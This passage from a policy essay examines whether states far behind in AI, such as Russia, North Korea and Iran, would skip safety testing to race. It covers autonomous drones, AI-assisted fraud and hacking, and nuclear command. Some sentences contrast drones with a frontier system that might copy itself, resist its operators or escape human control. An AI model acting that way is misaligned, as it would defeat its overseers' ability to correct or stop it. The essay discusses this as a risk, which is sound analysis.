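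Sanctions and emigration have made the shortage worse. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Russian imports of chips needed for AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the invasion of Ukraine. At least 100,000 IT specialists left Russia in 2022 and haven't returned. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion.

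North Korea is further behind. In 2024 it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea, and export controls stop it from buying advanced chips in large numbers (Khang Vu of Boston College, *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI*, The Diplomat, via QOSHE, 2026). It may get around some of these limits by renting computing power from foreign cloud companies (hi-tech.ua, *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*).

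Less information is available about Iran. Its technology companies grew quickly in the 2010s, when sanctions kept foreign competitors out. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) says that members of the elite then seized successful businesses, and many entrepreneurs gave up. If that account is right, lifting sanctions wouldn't be enough to make Iran a serious competitor.

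### Why skipping safety work wouldn't win the race

Suppose a Russian developer is three years behind the leader and would spend three months testing each model for dangers. If it skipped the tests once, it would still be 33 months behind. At an enmity of 0.6, the shortcut would be worth the risk to the distant laggard in the first section's table only if it added more than about seven percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning. Saving three months can't raise Russia's chances that much, let alone Iran's or North Korea's.

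That calculation assumes the shortcut adds an 11% risk of disaster, but taking it with a model far below the frontier may add almost none. As with Chinese developers, that low risk could explain a lack of safety testing in Russia even if the government isn't desperate.

The behavior of these states fits the prediction that countries far behind copy instead of racing. Russia's strategy names the United States and China as the leading AI powers and concentrates on using AI in industry, government and weapons. North Korea prefers "the path of least resistance over original development", according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), and has often reused open-source projects with few changes. But a state that badly wanted to gamble on frontier AI and couldn't get the chips would behave in much the same way, so this behavior is better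 evidence of what these states can do than of what they would be willing to do.

### Russian drones that choose their own targets

A military drone needs only enough AI to navigate and recognise a few kinds of object. Ukrainian investigators keep finding the Nvidia Jetson Orin in Russian weapons. This computer is sold for robots and other small machines and starts at $249. American export controls on data centre chips don't cover it.

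Jamming gives both sides in Ukraine a strong reason to use such computers, because a drone that depends on a radio link may crash or miss when it loses contact with its pilot. Suppose that 20 of every 100 piloted drones hit their targets, while 40 of every 100 self-guided drones do and another five hit something their operators didn't intend. An army that switches doubles its hits. The five mistakes may kill civilians in the enemy's country, but they do little harm to the officers who ordered the switch. In the terms of the rule, v − w is large and most of the disaster falls on people whose losses the decision-maker ignores.

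The V2U is an attack drone that Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia used in combat from February 2025. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Bondar concludes that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, and that it was probably fully autonomous because intercepted drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator can take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile phone connection. The accounts may differ because Russia built more than one version or flew the same drone in different ways.

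A later case is better documented. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators launched it towards a petrol station and left the final aim to software that could recognise objects such as propane tanks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that earlier Russian AI-guided drones generally waited for a pilot to confirm the target, but those tested between May and July 2026 did not.

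It is hard to say how much the drone's autonomy mattered. Russian operators, not software, chose to attack a petrol station in a city. The drone then failed to avoid a building, which was a failure of navigation rather than target recognition. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building, but one who had lost the signal couldn't have. Russia's clearest safety shortcut was trying out the system over a populated area, where any failure was likely to kill someone.

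Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who want to show Russia in a bad light and persuade other countries to tighten sanctions. But investigators also recovered unencrypted computers, from which they could read the maps and the list of targets. Without such wreckage, outsiders would know much less, because a drone that flies without a data link may leave no video or operator's log (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Finding a Jetson computer doesn't prove that a weapon picks its own targets. When Ukraine found one in a new Russian cruise missile, its intelligence agency claimed only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (*DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*).

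Russian companies also exaggerate. Bondar describes how the drone maker Kronshtadt promoted its Orion drone as increasingly autonomous and promised aircraft that would direct swarms of smaller ones. Specialists who examined captured Orions found no advanced computer on board, and neither public evidence nor Bondar's Ukrainian military contacts confirmed that the swarms existed. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

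Little is public about how Russia tests these weapons. A draft Russian AI law from March 2026 exempted defence and security uses from its rules. Russian commanders still have a practical reason to be careful, since a drone that goes wrong on a long flight could attack their own troops. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Ukrainian specialists give this risk as a reason to keep an operator involved. The danger to friendly forces is much smaller once a drone is over an enemy city.

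### North Korean and Iranian uses

As far as outsiders can tell, AI helps North Korea more with fraud and hacking than with weapons. Its agents pose as foreign programmers to get remote jobs and send their wages home. In one case that 38 North describes, an agent fed the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies offering AI work showed interest in him on the same day. The case comes from one investigator's unpublished notes, so others can't check it. From the third quarter of 2025, investigators saw more of these workers using faked faces and altered voices. North Korean hackers also use AI to write malicious code and convincing emails.

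North Korea faces almost no conflict between speed and safety in these uses. If a language model gives a bad answer, the agent fails one interview and applies for another job. The harm is the purpose of the operation, not the result of a skipped precaution.

North Korea's AI weapons are harder to assess. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Ким Чен Ын поручил ускорить развитие беспилотных вооружений с применением ИИ* (2026), citing North Korean state media, reports that in October 2026 Kim Jong Un called putting AI into unmanned weapons the first task in modernising the armed forces. North Korea claims to have tested drones with AI, but the American analyst Bruce Bennett told The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* that it was unclear how much of the flying was done by humans. CSIS (2026) found that two North Korean drones copy the shape of American ones but lack similarly advanced equipment. Combat data from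 Ukraine may help North Korea, although Vu doubts that it will suit a war in Korea, where Seoul is only 50 kilometres from the border.

The best public evidence of Iran's use of AI concerns hacking and propaganda. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used its Gemini model more than any other government-backed hackers it had identified, for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive emails. It found that AI made their work faster without giving them new kinds of attack. Google could see only how its own product was used, and the models have improved a great deal since. Iranian officials have also claimed that some of their missiles and drones use AI, but there is little public evidence for this.

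### Nuclear weapons and old AI

None of these cases resembles losing control of a frontier AI system. A drone that hits the wrong building can't copy itself, resist its operators or improve its own abilities, and the danger from it ends when it crashes. Large numbers of drones could still kill many people, and Russia plans to make about 130,000 large unmanned aircraft a year by 2030. But the harm grows roughly with the number of weapons, whereas a single frontier system that escaped human control might cause a disaster on its own.

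The main exception is nuclear command. North Korea's ruling party announced in 2026 that every branch of the armed forces would adopt AI, including the one that operates its nuclear missiles. Vu warns that Kim might let an automated system retaliate if it lost contact with him. The system could mistake a communications failure for an attack, and North Korea would have to train it mostly on simulations. North Korea could therefore cause a shared disaster even with AI years out of date.

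Kim might think that risk is worth taking. Suppose he believes there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that kills him, and that automatic retaliation would deter attackers enough to halve it. Suppose the system also adds a 0.5% chance each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which would kill him too. His yearly risk of being killed would then fall from 2% to 1.5%. South Korea, Japan and the United States would share the risk of an accidental war without having agreed to it.

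Kim also has an alternative that doesn't need AI. According to Vu, North Korea already plans to let field commanders launch nuclear weapons themselves, and a 2022 law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Because these arrangements already deter an attack on Kim, an AI system would add less than the example assumes. No public evidence shows that North Korea has given a computer the authority to launch. As with the small nuclear arsenals discussed earlier, North Korea would be tempted to loosen control because it feared a surprise attack, and falling behind in AI matters only if it makes such an attack more likely.

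### Have these rulers tied their survival to AI?

A ruler who expected to fall from power after losing the AI race might gamble even with a tiny chance of winning. Vladimir Putin came close to describing the race in those terms in 2017, when he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November 2026 he told a conference in Moscow that the situation had changed "radically", and that having the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority (TASS's *IN BRIEF*). He also warned that the most advanced models were becoming more expensive and might never pay for themselves, which could endanger the banks that financed them (Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026)).

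Putin may not believe these statements, since a leader whose country can't win has a reason to play down the value of winning. But the statements would also make it easier for him to survive losing, and a ruler planning to stake everything on AI would be unlikely to tell the public that first place isn't worth much.

Putin's stated fear is dependence on foreigners. He has called Russian language models vital to the country's sovereignty because such models can influence what whole nations think (Bryanski's *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (2025)). In 2026 he warned that foreign suppliers might press a "button" and stop everything working. Russia can reduce that danger with a mediocre model of its own, without being first. For the same reason, he wants Russia to set its own safety requirements and has called for rules on what AI agents may not do without human supervision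 (Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026)).

Russian spending plans don't suggest a desperate race either. The AI strategy aims for companies to invest 850 billion roubles (about $11 billion) a year in AI by 2030, which is about 6% of the 13.5 trillion roubles the government planned to spend on defence in 2025. Putin did create a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, and its members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. Their presence shows that he cares about controlling the technology, but not that he would lose power without the best version of it.

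Kim Jong Un relies on nuclear weapons for his survival and treats AI as a way to improve his army. In August 2024, Iran's supreme leader at the time, Ali Khamenei, told the cabinet that powerful countries might set up an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency and make others ask permission to use the technology. He wanted Iran to master AI before that happened. His reason for speed was again concern about being shut out rather than about coming second.

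The political motive is much stronger on the battlefield. Putin has tied his rule closely to the war in Ukraine, and better drones could affect that war within months. The technology already exists, and a failed drone is unlikely to harm him. These are close to the conditions in which gambling for resurrection is most likely. They could make him more willing to use a poorly tested weapon, but they give him no extra reason to rush development of a frontier model.

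### What could bring a distant state closer

A state far behind in AI could become more dangerous by getting closer to first place, which improves its chance of winning the race. It could also become more dangerous by getting better AI to use, even if it never catches up.

| Change | Chance of being first to build frontier AI | What the state can field |
|---|---|---|
| It steals a leading model | Rises, but may fall when the leader's next model appears | Improves at once |
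| Open-weight models improve | Hardly changes, since everyone can use them | Improves at once |
| Training becomes cheaper | Hardly changes, since leaders save too | Improves over several years |
| Another state supplies chips | Rises only with very large supplies | Improves gradually |

North Korea has the clearest route to stealing an AI model. 38 North reports that some North Korean programmers who hide their identities look for jobs at AI companies and have permission to steal from their employers. North Korea would still need enough chips to run a stolen model, and far more to train the next one.

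Open-weight models already provide much of Russia's AI capability, and their effect grows as they improve. If an open-weight model could find and attack weaknesses in computer networks without much human help, a state years away from building one could release it against an enemy. The state would then risk the system attacking the wrong targets, perhaps including the state's own allies. This risk is more like losing control of a frontier system than any of the risks in the drone cases.

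Gains in training efficiency take longer to help trailing developers. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, a developer with one two-hundredth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in a little under five years. The leader would have moved ahead by then, so the trailing developer might still be just as far behind. But if it lacked the leader's safety knowledge, its model could be more dangerous than the leader's was at the same level of ability.

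China is the most likely supplier of chips to Russia. In May 2026, Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat, and China and Hong Kong provided 92% of Russia's imported AI chips and related parts in 2024, up from about 22% in 2021. But Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, so China has little reason to give Russia enough to create another competitor.

### Friendly states that are also behind

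The United Kingdom, France, South Korea and India also trail far behind the United States, but they have less to lose. American companies sell them access to leading models, and an American victory wouldn't threaten their governments, so their enmity towards the leader is lower. That gives them less reason to take shortcuts. The rule predicts that they won't gamble on frontier AI, but it predicts the same for Russia because its chance of winning is so small. We can't tell from this comparison which of the two causes matters more.

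Britain fits the prediction best. It set up AISI, the first government institute of its kind, in 2023 and has used it mainly to examine other countries' models. This gives Britain, which has no leading company of its own, some influence over states that do. Britain also loses little if a model is delayed, because the delay mostly harms foreign developers. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it then put off the legislation, partly to stay attractive to investors.

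In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to soften the European Union's planned rules for general-purpose models, which French officials feared would hold back the French developer Mistral. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay to parts of the law, although the company also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice that month. These are the most direct signs that a friendly state that is behind in AI will accept fewer precautions for a chance to catch up. The danger was probably small, because Mistral's models were well behind the frontier.

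South Korea regulates AI while investing heavily in it. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires extra safety measures for very large models, and the government has paid several national teams to build their own models. But the threshold for these measures is 10²⁶ training operations, which is higher than Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, so Korean developers can train much larger models than Yandex's without having to follow those rules. In November 2025, India chose guidelines instead of a new law, while subsidising chips for its developers.

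None of these policies looks reckless, and low enmity is only one possible reason. All four countries are democracies with courts and a fairly free press, and France must also follow European law. Their developers' models are also too weak to need the strictest precautions, so the governments haven't had to choose between safety and a realistic chance of leading.

Ukraine is a better test of whether friendship with the leading country makes a lagging one careful. It can buy American models and has no reason to fear an American victory in AI, yet its drones have also attacked without human control. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Ukraine's reported targets were military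 equipment, soldiers and fuel stores, while Russia tested its system on a petrol station in a city, so the two governments didn't accept the same risk to civilians. But both removed the human operator because jamming was making piloted drones fail and neither wanted to lose the war.
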